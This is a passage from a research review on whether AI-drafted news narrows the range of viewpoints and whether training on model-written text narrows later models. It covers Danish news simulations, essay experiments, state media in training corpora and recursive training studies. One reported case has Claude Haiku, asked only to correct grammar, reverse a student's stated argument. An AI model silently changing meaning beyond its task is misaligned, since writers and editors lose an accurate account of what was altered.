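*w*²*A* + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*M* + (1 − *w*)²*H*

Dolezal and colleagues don't report the average similarity between an AI-written page and a human-written one. If it equals the average between two human-written pages, raising the AI-written share of pages from zero to 35% would increase overall similarity by about 4%. If it is halfway between the average for two human-written pages and the average for two AI-written pages, the increase would be about 12%.

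This evidence isn't specific to news, which has a smaller share of AI text than the web as a whole. It also includes no comparisons of accounts of the same event, which a study of viewpoints in news would need.

### Rewriting a year of Danish news

Johansen and Baumann (2025), in *Imitating AI agents increase diversity in homogeneous information environments*, compared articles about the same event. They grouped 104,761 articles that Danish outlets published online in 2022 into 9,267 events with at least five articles each.

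They then simulated what would happen if outlets used models to imitate one another. For each event, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the articles with versions written by GPT-4o, DeepSeek or Llama. Each new version either rewrote one article about the event or combined two, in the usual style of the outlet whose article it replaced.

The effect depended on how varied the coverage already was. In the full collection, articles about the same event had an average similarity of 0.79, partly because many outlets relied on the national news agency, Ritzau. Replacing some of these articles with model-written versions made the coverage more varied.

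When Johansen and Baumann left out the articles that relied on Ritzau, average similarity was 0.70 before any rewriting. In this smaller set, rewriting single articles tended to make the coverage more alike, while combining two articles made it more varied. The paper's full title covers both effects, but the title of an earlier version from March 2025, *Autonomous AI imitators increase diversity in homogeneous information ecosystems*, leaves out the possible decrease.

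Rewriting an article with a model can make it more or less similar to other coverage. Suppose four papers cover the Aldermere vote. Reprints of the same agency story have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and any other pair of human-written articles has a similarity of 0.55. A model's version has a similarity of 0.70 to every other article.

| Coverage before | Article that the model's version replaces | Average similarity before | Average similarity after |
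|---|---|---|---|
| Three agency reprints and one original report | A reprint | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Four original reports | An original report | 0.55 | 0.63 |

The model's version makes coverage more varied when the articles are reprints, because it differs from them more than they differ from each other. When the articles are original reports, it makes coverage more uniform, because it is closer to them than they are to each other. Johansen and Baumann compare this to a gravity well, in which the model pulls every article towards the kind of text it is most likely to write.

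The example also shows how the average difference between articles can rise while the spread of those differences falls. A reprint has similarities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.55 to the other three articles, with an average of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.19. The model's version that replaces it has a similarity of 0.70 to all three, so it differs more from them on average, but the standard deviation is zero.

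The simulation had a milder version of this pattern. Model-written articles were on average 0.04 to 0.10 less similar to other articles on the same event than human-written articles were, depending on the model. The standard deviation of those similarities was 0.02 to 0.03 lower. The model-written articles also varied less in length and in number of names.

The extra variety didn't come from new facts. The models dropped names and numbers from the original articles much more often than they added new ones. They dropped more when combining two articles than when rewriting one. DeepSeek's versions were much longer than the human-written articles but contained fewer names and numbers.

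An article can leave out a person's name and still report their view. But if "Mrs Patel, who has run the bakery for 20 years" becomes "some residents", readers can no longer tell who objected or why that person might be well informed. If the rewrite omits the bakery entirely, it probably omits the objection too.

The result also depends on what the researchers asked for. In one of their standard prompts, they requested a "verbose, restructured, and expansive" version, so the new articles could be expected to differ from the originals. An editor who asks a model to tidy a reporter's draft may get much less variety.

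The second collection also starts with lower similarity partly because of how the researchers selected its articles. They excluded any article that cited Ritzau or had a similarity above 0.65 to one of the agency's stories, which removed many similar articles. This doesn't undermine the comparison between varied and uniform coverage, but it means that the second collection doesn't represent a real news market without an agency.

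Readers seem to notice the differences that embeddings measure. Johansen and Baumann asked 1,201 Danes to rate the similarity of short extracts, and the average ratings closely followed the embedding scores. However, the researchers used only five pairs of extracts and asked about similarity in general rather than viewpoint. They say they didn't study ideological positions.

### Which sources reporters find

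The models in the Danish simulation worked from finished articles. In a newsroom, a model can also influence a story earlier, when a reporter uses it for research, and the finished article won't show which sources the reporter missed.

Yu and colleagues call the range of sources and perspectives that a reporter can reach through such a tool the "AI-mediated source horizon". A source can drop out at four stages:

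- It may not exist online, as with an interview that nobody has done yet.
- The tool may be unable to retrieve it.
- The tool may retrieve it but leave it out of the answer.
- The reporter may see it and decide not to use it.

A journalist in China described problems at the second stage. Her tool couldn't find Arabic material about a foundation in the Middle East, and it couldn't read the WeChat accounts where many Chinese companies publish announcements. When she researched a subject she had covered before, the tool returned only her own earlier stories.

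The wording of a question can also change which views appear in a model's answer. One interviewee asked about the same subject in two ways and got opposite answers, both supported by articles from the same outlet. Another found that models' answers tended to follow the angle in the question. A reporter who asks why the bus lane will help Aldermere may get a good list of reasons and no objections.

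Using AI for research can also widen the choice of sources. A journalist at a German public broadcaster said that reporters fall into routines and keep returning to experts they know. For a reporter who always calls the same transport professor, even an ordinary list of other names from a model could be an improvement.

Yu and colleagues also checked whether such tools could find publicly available information. In one case, they asked three AI systems an open question about figures in a German investigation. Two didn't find the figures, and the third gave incorrect ones. All three answered correctly once the researchers supplied the web address. A reporter who doesn't already know about a source may therefore never learn of it from these tools.

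The researchers chose these cases to show how information can disappear, so the cases don't show how often it happens. The researchers also didn't compare the tools with an ordinary search engine, which can miss sources too. It remains unclear whether using AI for research narrows or widens the choice of sources overall.

The interviewees mostly treated these problems as errors to fix with better prompts or more checking. They worried about diversity mainly when discussing news tailored to different readers. When Yu and colleagues had models adapt articles for different audiences, the versions of an article differed only because each left out different facts. Of the essential points that appeared in Gemini's version for language learners or its version for specialists, about a third appeared in only one of the two.

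### Experiments with opinion essays

Experiments can show more directly whether a model changes what people argue. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 writers to write 300 short essays on ten questions, such as what students most need to learn at school. In each of 100 sessions, a writer wrote three essays on different questions: one alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a version tuned on human feedback. The models suggested continuations and supplied about a third of the text in the essays written with them.

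The researchers then used another model to summarise each essay as a list of key points and measured how much the lists overlapped:

| How people wrote the essays | Average overlap between key points | Share of key points that were distinct |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.154 | 94% |
| With GPT-3 | 0.158 | 93% |
| With InstructGPT | 0.166 | 88% |

Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. The writers' own sentences were as varied as before, so the narrowing came from the model's text. GPT-3 supplied just as much text without a significant effect, which supports the idea that post-training makes models produce common answers more often.

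The effect was modest, with about 8% more overlap than when people wrote alone. The measure relies on shared words, so it may count two essays that make the same point in different words as making different points, and part of the increase could come from repeated phrasing. The shares of distinct points also depend on how similar two points must be to count as the same, although InstructGPT had the lowest share at every setting the researchers tried.

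In a later experiment on stance, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o mini. Neutral answers were nearly 70% more common among people who let the model write much of their essay.

This comparison is less reliable than one between the randomly assigned groups, because people in the AI group chose how much to use the model, and the researchers separated heavy users from light users afterwards. Someone without a strong opinion about money may be more willing to let a model write the essay, and would probably have written a neutral one anyway.

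Abdulhai and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test. They took 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021 as possible opinion pieces for a local newspaper. The students had revised their essays after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models and compared the results.

The students' revisions changed the essays' embeddings slightly, in many directions. The models' revisions changed them more, mostly in the same direction, and moved the essays into a region that contained no human-written essays. This happened even when the researchers asked for minimal edits.

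Embeddings mix style with meaning, so the shift alone doesn't prove that the arguments changed. But some clearly did. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, changed this to say that the disadvantages did not outweigh the advantages. An editor checking spelling and fluency could easily miss such a reversal.

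Abdulhai and colleagues also found differences in professional writing. They examined peer reviews from a 2026 machine learning conference and found that about 21% of the reviews appeared to be AI-generated or heavily edited by AI. These reviews put less weight on whether a paper was clear and important, and more on whether others could reproduce the work and use it at larger scale. Their scores were also a full point higher on average. This resembles a change of frame, although the reviewers who used models may have had different priorities to begin with.

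### Assistants with an opinion

A model that leans towards one side could also change what the writer believes. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some received suggestions from an assistant that the researchers had deliberately biased. In a survey afterwards, their views had moved towards the assistant's position.

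An earlier version, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, also reports that the views in the essays shifted in the same direction. Most participants didn't realise the assistant was biased.

Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, worries about the effect of many people using the same biased model, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The experiments show that a biased assistant can change people's views, but not how biased ordinary models are on the subjects newspapers cover.

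Views can shift towards one position without becoming less varied. If everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, the average view changes but the differences between people stay the same. Those differences shrink by 10% if everyone instead moves 10% of the way from their own view to the assistant's. To measure narrowing, researchers would need to report the spread of views as well as the average.

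These essay experiments apply most directly to opinion pages, where large national newspapers use AI more than they do in news reports. However, a politician writing an op-ed from a fixed position may be harder to influence than a paid participant in a study. A news reporter has less freedom to change the argument but still decides which facts come first and whom to quote.

### Why the way people use a model matters

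Reviews of many experiments find that AI makes people's ideas more alike, but they disagree about how much. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of creative work in *Does generative AI make us think alike?* and found a small but reliable effect. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives its size as *d* = 0.334, about a third of a standard deviation. If the similarity scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen piece from the AI group would resemble the rest of its group more than a randomly chosen piece from the human group resembles the rest of its own about 59% of the time.

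An earlier review, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found a much larger fall in the diversity of ideas (*g* = −0.86). It combined only six results, and its margin of error runs from −0.40 to −1.33. The newer estimate is probably more reliable because it uses far more evidence.

de Rooij and Biskjaer found stronger effects when the task limited which ideas would fit. News has tight limits too, since every reporter at the Aldermere meeting has to cover the same vote. That might make the effect larger in news than in open-ended creative work, but the limits also come from facts that a reporter can check, which a writer of stories doesn't have. The effect isn't confined to laboratories, however. According to PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, the review also found a small reduction in the diversity of ideas in studies of real-world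 use.

Some ways of using a model avoid the problem. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) reports experiments in which people who answered a model's questions produced more varied ideas than people who received ideas from it in one step. The ideas of those who answered questions were also more varied after the conversation than before. In Aldermere, a question from a model such as "Did anyone dispute the evidence?" could have led the reporter back to the line about the traffic survey.

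Varying the instructions can also help. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, repeated an earlier experiment in which AI plot ideas had made people's stories more alike, but they gave the model ten different personas and had it write 300 plots. The resulting stories were about as varied as those people wrote without AI. A newspaper chain that puts every story through one tool with one prompt varies its instructions very little.

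### What real model-drafted articles show

The closest evidence from published news is about whether AI wrote the quotations. Russell and colleagues ran the detector Pangram on quotations in 30,462 newspaper articles. At least one quotation looked AI-written in 23.9% of the articles that Pangram flagged as AI-written, compared with 3.4% of those it labelled human-written.

An AI-written quotation could be invented, or it could come from a real press office that used a model to write its statement. Either way, the study records how the quotation was probably written, not whose opinion it gives. An article could have only human-written quotations, all from the council, or it could have an AI-written quotation from the only shopkeeper in the story.

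Quotations are also harder for a detector to classify because they are short. But the result suggests that in most model-drafted articles with quotations, the quotations are still entirely human-written. A model drafting from a reporter's notes can preserve the views in them, but it may also leave some out.

Ansari and colleagues compared the style of AI-written and human-written opinion paragraphs rather than the positions they took.

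### Why the findings seem to conflict

Some studies find that models make style more uniform but preserve meaning, while others find almost the opposite. They compare different things:

| Study | Texts compared | Result for style | Result for meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourati and colleagues | Stories and abstracts before and after a model rewrote them | Usually less varied | Mostly preserved in each text |
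| Dolezal and colleagues | Unrelated web pages | No significant change | Flagged pages more alike |
| Johansen and Baumann | News articles about the same event | Length and number of names less varied | More varied where coverage was uniform, but sometimes less where it was varied |
| Padmakumar and He | Essays on the same question | More repeated phrases with InstructGPT | More similar key points with InstructGPT |

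"Meaning" refers to a different comparison in each row. Sourati and colleagues compared each rewritten text with its own original. Dolezal and colleagues compared pages regardless of subject, so their result can change when people start writing about different subjects.

The style results differ for a similar reason. Dolezal and colleagues counted shared sequences of three letters, a method that could miss a habit such as ending every story on a hopeful note. Fitterer and colleagues measured the variety of words in news articles, not how closely the articles resembled one another.

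The results suggest that a model usually keeps an article's main point, loses some of its details, and brings its own habits to everything it writes. Whether this narrows the news depends on what the model replaces. If it rewrites agency copy that twenty papers would have printed anyway, few viewpoints are at risk. The loss is much greater if it replaces the only report by someone who went to Mill Street.

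### A study that could settle the question

The best test would be an experiment with real newsrooms that cover the same events, such as council meetings and court hearings. Researchers would assign whole events at random, because the variety of coverage depends on all the articles about an event. There would be three groups:

- For some events, every reporter writes without a model.
- For others, every reporter drafts with the same model.
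- For the rest, each newsroom drafts with a different model.

The third group would test whether different models balance one another out. Reporters in each group would do their own reporting and hand over their notes, so the researchers could list the available facts and positions before anyone started writing.

Coders who didn't know how each article was written would record its stance, its main frame, whom it quoted and which of the listed facts it included. They would measure variety within each article and between articles about the same event. If the reporters' notes were equally varied in every group, but the model-drafted articles used fewer frames or left out the same objections, drafting with models would be the likely cause of the narrowing.

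Such a study would need to be fairly large. Suppose 20% of stories normally lead with people who expect to lose from a decision, and drafting with a model cuts that to 11%. Researchers would need about 250 independent articles in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But articles about the same event tend to resemble one another, so with five articles per event and a correlation of 0.2 between them, each group would need about 455 articles, or 91 events.

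A separate experiment could test research tools by letting some reporters use them before choosing their sources. The researchers would compare the reporters' notes as well as their finished articles, since a tool might lead one reporter to a new expert and another to skip a shopkeeper they would otherwise have called.

A cheaper study could start with the newspaper articles Russell and colleagues have already collected. Researchers could find events that both flagged and unflagged articles covered, then code the frames and sources in each. The main difficulty is that newspapers with few reporters may use AI more and also have less time to find people to interview. Comparing each newspaper's coverage before and after it adopted AI would help, provided it hadn't lost reporters in the meantime.

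## Whether training on model-written text narrows the next model

News narrowed by AI drafting would make later models narrower only if the news in their training text affects what they write. Research on state media shows that it can. In other experiments, researchers have trained models repeatedly on model-written text, but they used small models and far more of that text than a real corpus contains.

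### How news in a corpus can change a model's answers

Governments that control the press also influence language models through the models' training text, according to *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). Most of the paper's six studies concern China.

The researchers first looked for state-coordinated text in CulturaX, a public web corpus with 189.5 million Chinese-language documents. They compared five-word sequences in each document with those in state-scripted news articles and a Communist Party study app. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the project's website, reports that about 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched closely, 41 times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was 24% among documents that mention the party's plenums, its major policy meetings,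 so a source that supplies very little of a corpus can still supply much of its text on one subject.

Waight and colleagues then tested the effect directly on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. They trained copies of it further on scripted news, other state-controlled news or general web text from CulturaX. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that after training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in about 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect. The comparisons used Chinese-language questions about China.

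The other two collections also made the answers more favourable, though less so, which suggests that part of the effect doesn't depend on scripting. The effect also spread to other languages, especially those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese.

At 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each, the 6,400 added articles would equal only about three millionths of the roughly 2 trillion tokens in Llama 2's original training text. But the model was trained on them last and in one block, which probably gave them much more influence than they would have had if Meta had scattered them through the original corpus. The experiment shows that news can change a model's answers, but not how large the change would be in ordinary pretraining.

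Developers of commercial models don't publish their training text, so the researchers had to look for signs of its influence in the models' answers. Nine people compared Chinese and English answers to the same questions without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries, models' answers were more favourable to the government when they were in the language of a country with a less free press.

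That last result is a correlation and could have other causes. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects its choice of training text, the languages its model supports and its rules for moderating answers. Outsiders can't easily separate these influences.

Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, says in an article from Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2026) that states can influence models without meaning to. A newsroom that drafts with a model could do the same. But these studies measure how favourable answers are, not how much they vary.

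### State media's share of different languages

The influence of one type of source may depend on how much other text exists in the same language. Li, Haider and colleagues, who identified state media in the FineWeb corpora by web address, found very large differences:

| Language | Share of pages from state media |
|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% |
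| Turkish | 3.4% |
| Russian | 1.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% |
| English (2025) | 0.19% |

"State media" here includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. All the Nynorsk pages come from independent outlets, while 83% of the Arabic pages come from government-controlled outlets.

The Chinese figure is about an eighth of the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found by matching text. They studied a different corpus, but much of the gap probably comes from other sites that reprint or quote official text. A search by web address misses those sites, and it would also miss copies of a model-drafted story.

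The English share is close to the earlier estimate that model-drafted news makes up 0.12% of an English corpus. Similar shares could still have different effects, because state-controlled outlets tend to push one government's position, while model-drafted news covers many subjects, from weather to council votes.

On some subjects, nearly all state media text comes from one side. Li, Haider and colleagues compared 215,984 English articles from Russian state-controlled outlets with 4,066 from Ukrainian ones and sorted the facts in them into 1,476 topics. More than 1,100 topics contained only facts from Russian outlets. Where the coverage overlapped, the framing could be opposite. Crimea had "rejoined Russia" in one account and been annexed by Russia in the other.

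The researchers tested how such articles affect models by letting models consult the articles while answering questions about disputed territories. They didn't train models on the articles, so the test provides little evidence about the effects of pretraining.

### Repeated training on model-written text

In four experiments, researchers had a model write new text, trained another model on it and repeated the process. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (Guo, Shang and colleagues, 2023) used news summaries, research abstracts and stories. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used American political news. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025) used social media posts and Wikipedia, and tested political lean on tweets by US senators. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) used short professional biographies.

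| Experiment | Parameters | Rounds, including the first on human text | Model-written share after the first round | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 350 million | 6 | All, or about 80% in one test | Variety of wording, grammar and meaning |
| Wang and colleagues | About 124 million | 11 | All, unless they kept some real articles | Political lean |
| Kovač and colleagues | 1 to 2 billion | 20 | Varied between tests | Quality, variety of meaning and political lean |
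| Proskurina and colleagues | 500 million | 6 | About 60% of each biography in the main test | Gaps between men and women |

Kovač and colleagues assembled five sets of senators' tweets, ranging from entirely right-leaning to entirely left-leaning. In each round, they trained a fresh model on a pool of tweets, then added its output and some new human tweets to the pool. A strong lean in either direction shrank over the 20 rounds. A moderate left lean grew, and a moderate right lean turned into a left one.

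These averages don't show that the range of viewpoints narrowed. The share of neutral tweets rose while the shares of strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing ones fell, so a model could become less biased and less varied at the same time. Suppose half of Aldermere's stories lead with the planners and half with the shopkeepers. If a model replaces them all with reports of only the vote, the average lean stays at zero even though both viewpoints are gone.

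In a test on general tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when models wrote one sixteenth of the new text in each round. They fell more when the share was an eighth or a quarter, and the losses levelled off when it reached about half. Even one sixteenth is about 50 times the estimated share of model-drafted news in an English corpus, although the share on some subjects could be much higher.

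Kovač and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia. The properties of the human text from one site usually predicted changes only in the model's writing for that site. Only three of the 21 statistically significant links were between different sites. If news behaves the same way, varied human writing elsewhere on the web may do little to keep a model's news stories varied. But the researchers told the models which kind of text to write, which may have helped keep the three kinds apart.

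### The experiment on political news

The experiment by Wang and colleagues is the most relevant of the four to viewpoints in news. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 1,518 articles split equally among left-leaning, centre and right-leaning outlets. They then prompted each model with pieces of the original articles to write a new set, and trained the next model on that set. A classifier labelled the political lean of the generated articles.

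After training on the balanced human-written articles, the first model already produced 53.7% right-leaning text. The share rose to 67.6% by the sixth round of training on model-written text and then levelled off. Centre-leaning articles stayed at about 35%, so left-leaning ones must have fallen from roughly 11% to almost none.

Human text limited the shift in this set-up. When the researchers instead kept 10% of the real articles in every round, only about 42% of the final model's articles leaned right. Keeping all the earlier text gave almost the same result.

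Much of the shift probably came from how the models generated text. They always chose the most likely next token, which is the most extreme form of sharpening, and their articles soon became repetitive. The first model, for example, turned an NBC News article about immigration into a few sentences repeated over and over. This text barely makes an argument, yet the classifier labelled it centre-leaning with 99.6% confidence, so labels for such text are weak evidence of viewpoint.

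In a second version, the researchers started with only centre-leaning articles and kept 10% of them in each round. The share of centre-leaning output rose from 72.9% to 88.2% while quality held up. Wang and colleagues treat this as bias growing without model collapse. But the model was also moving closer to the human articles it had learned from, which were all centre-leaning. The variety it lost came from its original training rather than from the news.

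*Bias Amplification* also examines whether changes in political lean and quality have separate causes inside the model. Of the 9,216 neurons, or units in the model's network, 3,243 changed along with political lean, 1,033 with quality and 389 with both. Two unrelated sets of those sizes would share about 363 neurons by chance, so the result fits the idea that the two problems arise separately. A later version of the paper (2025) adds simulations in which bias grows even without sampling error, as the sharpening formula would predict.

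### Whether variety falls before quality

Proskurina and colleagues report that unfairness grows before a model's general performance falls much. They trained a small version of Alibaba's Qwen on biographies of people in 28 professions. In the main test, the model produced each new biography by continuing from the first 30 tokens of a human-written one.

The researchers then asked the model to identify people's professions and scored how much its success differed between men and women. They also gave it MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam:

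| Round | Gender gap score | MMLU score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 42.1 | 16.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 10.6 |

The gap widened by 2.6 points in the first round, before the exam score had changed. That fits the claim that a model can become more stereotyped before its quality falls. But the gap also jumped by 4.5 points between two later rounds, so the first rise is weak evidence about timing. By the end, the model had lost ten points on the exam, a clear drop in quality.

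Perplexity improved throughout, but the researchers measured it on each round's own training text. Model-written text is easier to predict than human text, so a lower score doesn't mean the model got better. Wang and colleagues also saw perplexity improve while their generated articles turned into gibberish. To test whether quality holds up, researchers need to measure perplexity on the same human-written text in every round.

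The result also depended on the prompt. When Proskurina and colleagues gave the model three example biographies instead of an opening to continue, the gap rose to 18.8 by the second round but fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. By then, the model's exam score was about what guessing would give.

Over the rounds of training, the model linked women more strongly with nursing and men more strongly with professorships. A similar process could strengthen a viewpoint. For example, a model might link bus lanes more and more strongly with faster journeys.

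Guo and colleagues found that the wording of news summaries narrowed while their meaning stayed varied. In the human summaries, 81% of three-word sequences were distinct. The share fell to 69% in the first model's summaries and 49% in the sixth model's, while the average distance between the summaries' embeddings hardly changed.

This is only weak evidence that viewpoints stay varied. The models always summarised the same human-written articles, so the subjects stayed as varied as those articles. If every summary of a council vote left out the shopkeepers, the embedding score would barely change. The models also sampled at a temperature of 0.3 and from only the most probable words, which limited how much their wording could vary.

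For stories, most of the loss of variety came in the first step from human writing to model output. The share of distinct three-word sequences fell from 71% to 44%, then only to 39% over five more rounds. Mixing in new human stories, at about a fifth of the total, barely slowed the decline. Removing the 20% of model-written stories with the worst grammar scores sped it up. Developers' quality filters could have a similar effect if they select for conventional writing.

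### How far these experiments are from real pretraining

In all four experiments, researchers took models already trained on large collections of text and trained them further on a small, specialised set. Proskurina and colleagues used about 2 million tokens of human biographies, roughly a millionth as much text as Meta used to train Llama 2. A model can easily learn a small set closely, including its mistakes. Most of the tests also used a much higher share of model-written text than a web corpus contains.

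The experiments could also understate the risk. Guo et al. and Kovač et al. started every round from a fresh copy of an existing model, which restored whatever variety it had learned in its original training. In a real loop, that original training would also include model-written text.

Guo and colleagues considered a more realistic test but decided in 2023 that it wasn't possible. They had no suitable collection of model-written text that real users had posted online, and no reliable way to identify such text. Identifying it is less of a problem now, given how few false alarms Russell and colleagues found in their checks.

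### What released models show

If newer models had a narrower range of viewpoints than older ones, the trend would be hard to interpret because developers change many things between releases. For example, Wang and colleagues cite a study by Hamilton that found less variety of perspective in stories by GPT-3.5-turbo than in stories by earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo only months after ChatGPT, too early for model-written web pages to be a likely cause, so a change in post-training is a more plausible explanation.

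Comparing different companies' models can show whether newsrooms would keep more viewpoints by using several. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) describes a test in which models from Alibaba, Google and Meta summarised equal numbers of left-leaning, centre and right-leaning articles. About a third of an even-handed model's summaries would fall into each group.

The smaller Qwen models from Alibaba leaned left, with 44% to 54% left-leaning output. Two of Google's Gemma models produced 63% and 66% right-leaning output, and Meta's Llama models produced 50% to 56% right-leaning output. A newspaper chain that used both Qwen and Gemma might therefore balance left and right better than one that used only one of them.

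Centrist summaries made up only 4% to 22% of each model's output, so mixing these models wouldn't restore the centre. A summary that resembles a centrist outlet's reporting is different from a tweet with no strong lean, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the rise in neutral tweets that Kovač and colleagues found. A classifier may also be unreliable on summaries that combine left-wing and right-wing articles.

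Models from different regions can differ more than models from the same region. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* finds that Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English rated some political figures very differently. Local newspapers that all choose among a few American models would get less of this variety.

### Separating the corpus from post-training

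Post-training could make a model narrower even if its training data contained no model-written news. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the pre-training and post-training data of three families of open models, using language models to classify samples of documents by political lean.

About 5.4% of the documents in the pretraining corpora had a clear political lean, compared with about 2.5% in the post-training data. But the political documents in the post-training data were more one-sided. The pretraining corpora had between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, while the two post-training sets had about 4.5 and 6.3.

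The researchers also asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements and collected 2,160 answers to each. They grouped the statements into eight issues, such as migration and welfare, and compared the models' positions with those in the training text. The average correlation was 0.88. For Olmo 3, the correlation was already about 0.91 before post-training and rose to 0.96 after the first stage. On each issue, the model took the same side before and after.

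That suggests that pretraining had already set the direction of Olmo 3's political views. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove the corpus caused them. The positions in the different pretraining corpora had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's views would match another company's corpus almost as well as its own, and the comparison can't show which text they came from. The similarity is a reason to expect different companies' models to lean the same way on many issues.

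The researchers' score also reflects how consistent a model is. It is close to 1 or −1 when a model nearly always takes the same side, and close to 0 when it takes each side about equally often. A model that agrees with a statement 60% of the time would score about 0.2, and one that agrees 90% of the time would score about 0.8. Both lean toward agreeing, but the second disagrees a quarter as often.

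Ceron and colleagues found only weak scores in the models before post-training. This is partly because such models follow instructions poorly, so some of their apparent variety is noise. The pattern still fits the essay experiment by Padmakumar and He, in which only the post-trained model made people's points significantly more alike.

Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News*, found a similar difference in news. They had nine models write 56,700 articles from descriptions of 2,100 human-written ones. The models tuned to follow instructions had a consistent political bias and differed significantly from the untuned ones. The training loop can't explain this difference if the tuned and untuned models share their pretraining.

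Developers also commonly post-train models on examples that other models wrote, as Guo and colleagues note. A developer chooses those examples deliberately and may train on them heavily, while a model-drafted news story enters the training data only if a crawler collects it and several filters keep it. If models are learning narrow habits from one another, post-training may be a more important route than the news.

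### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares models pretrained in the same way with and without model-drafted news. Simply removing flagged articles from one of two corpora wouldn't make a fair comparison, because the two would then cover different outlets and events.

Researchers could make a fair comparison by using human and model reports of the same council meetings. They could collect the human-written reports and have models draft new ones from transcripts. One corpus would contain only the human reports. In others, model drafts would replace 9%, 50% or 90% of them. In a further corpus, human-written rewrites of a single press release could replace some of the reports, to test whether ordinary copying narrows a model just as much.

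The researchers would train several models on each corpus, since two training runs on the same text can give different results. Each model would write stories about meetings absent from its training data. Coders would record the frames and sources in the stories, and the researchers would measure each model's perplexity on new human-written reports. If the number of frames fell while perplexity stayed the same, that would be direct evidence that viewpoints narrow before quality falls.

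The researchers would test every model before and after identical post-training. If the models differed before post-training but were equally narrow afterwards, cleaning the corpus would do little for users of the finished products. To study later generations, the researchers would use the models trained on mixed news to write the drafts for the next corpus.

A large effect would be easy to detect. If model-drafted news cut the shopkeepers' frame from 11% of a model's stories to 5%, about 320 stories from each model would give an 80% chance of finding the difference. Detecting a fall from 11% to 10%, as in the earlier example where models write 9% of the training text, would take about 15,000 stories from each model. Models can write that many cheaply, but a classifier would have to label the frames in most of them.

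Pretraining many models is expensive, so researchers could start with a smaller test. They could copy the design that Waight and colleagues used with Llama 2, and train one open model further on 6,400 model-drafted articles and another on 6,400 human-written articles about the same events. This would exaggerate the effect, as the state media test probably did. But if the two models chose equally varied frames, a much smaller share of model-drafted news in a full corpus would be unlikely to matter.

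## Excluding model-written news by date, source and detector

Developers can already use several methods to exclude model-drafted news from a corpus, but all of them remove some human-written articles and miss some model-drafted ones. The simplest methods need only a date or a list of sites, while others examine the text itself, which takes more computation.

### Keeping only older text

The simplest rule is to use only pages that a crawler saved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because models drafted almost no news before then.

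A page's crawl date is safer than its printed date for excluding model-written news, because a crawler can't save a page before it exists, while a publisher can put a 2019 date on a new article. *DatedGPT* (2026), which describes models trained only on text from before a chosen year, points out that a page crawled in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but that doesn't matter here because the page is still older than the crawl. *SlopShape* (2026), a study of company blogs, took human-written posts from archive copies made before ChatGPT, then searched them for mentions of things that didn't yet exist on the stated date.

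The date rule also discards all the human-written news since 2022. If models draft 8% of recent English-language news, the rule discards more than 11 human-written articles for every model-drafted one. A debate that began in 2024 would be missing from the corpus, along with all its viewpoints.

Researchers can accept this loss when they need a sample of human writing. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a reference collection of about 600 billion tokens, including news, limited where feasible to text written by December 2022. But companies that sell models want their models to have recent knowledge, and *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists data cut-offs as late as June 2026 for Anthropic's current models.

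A date limit on the pretraining corpus also doesn't keep model-written text out of post-training, where many of the example answers come from recent models. *DatedGPT* therefore had to build new question-and-answer sets from dated documents.

### Choosing trusted sites

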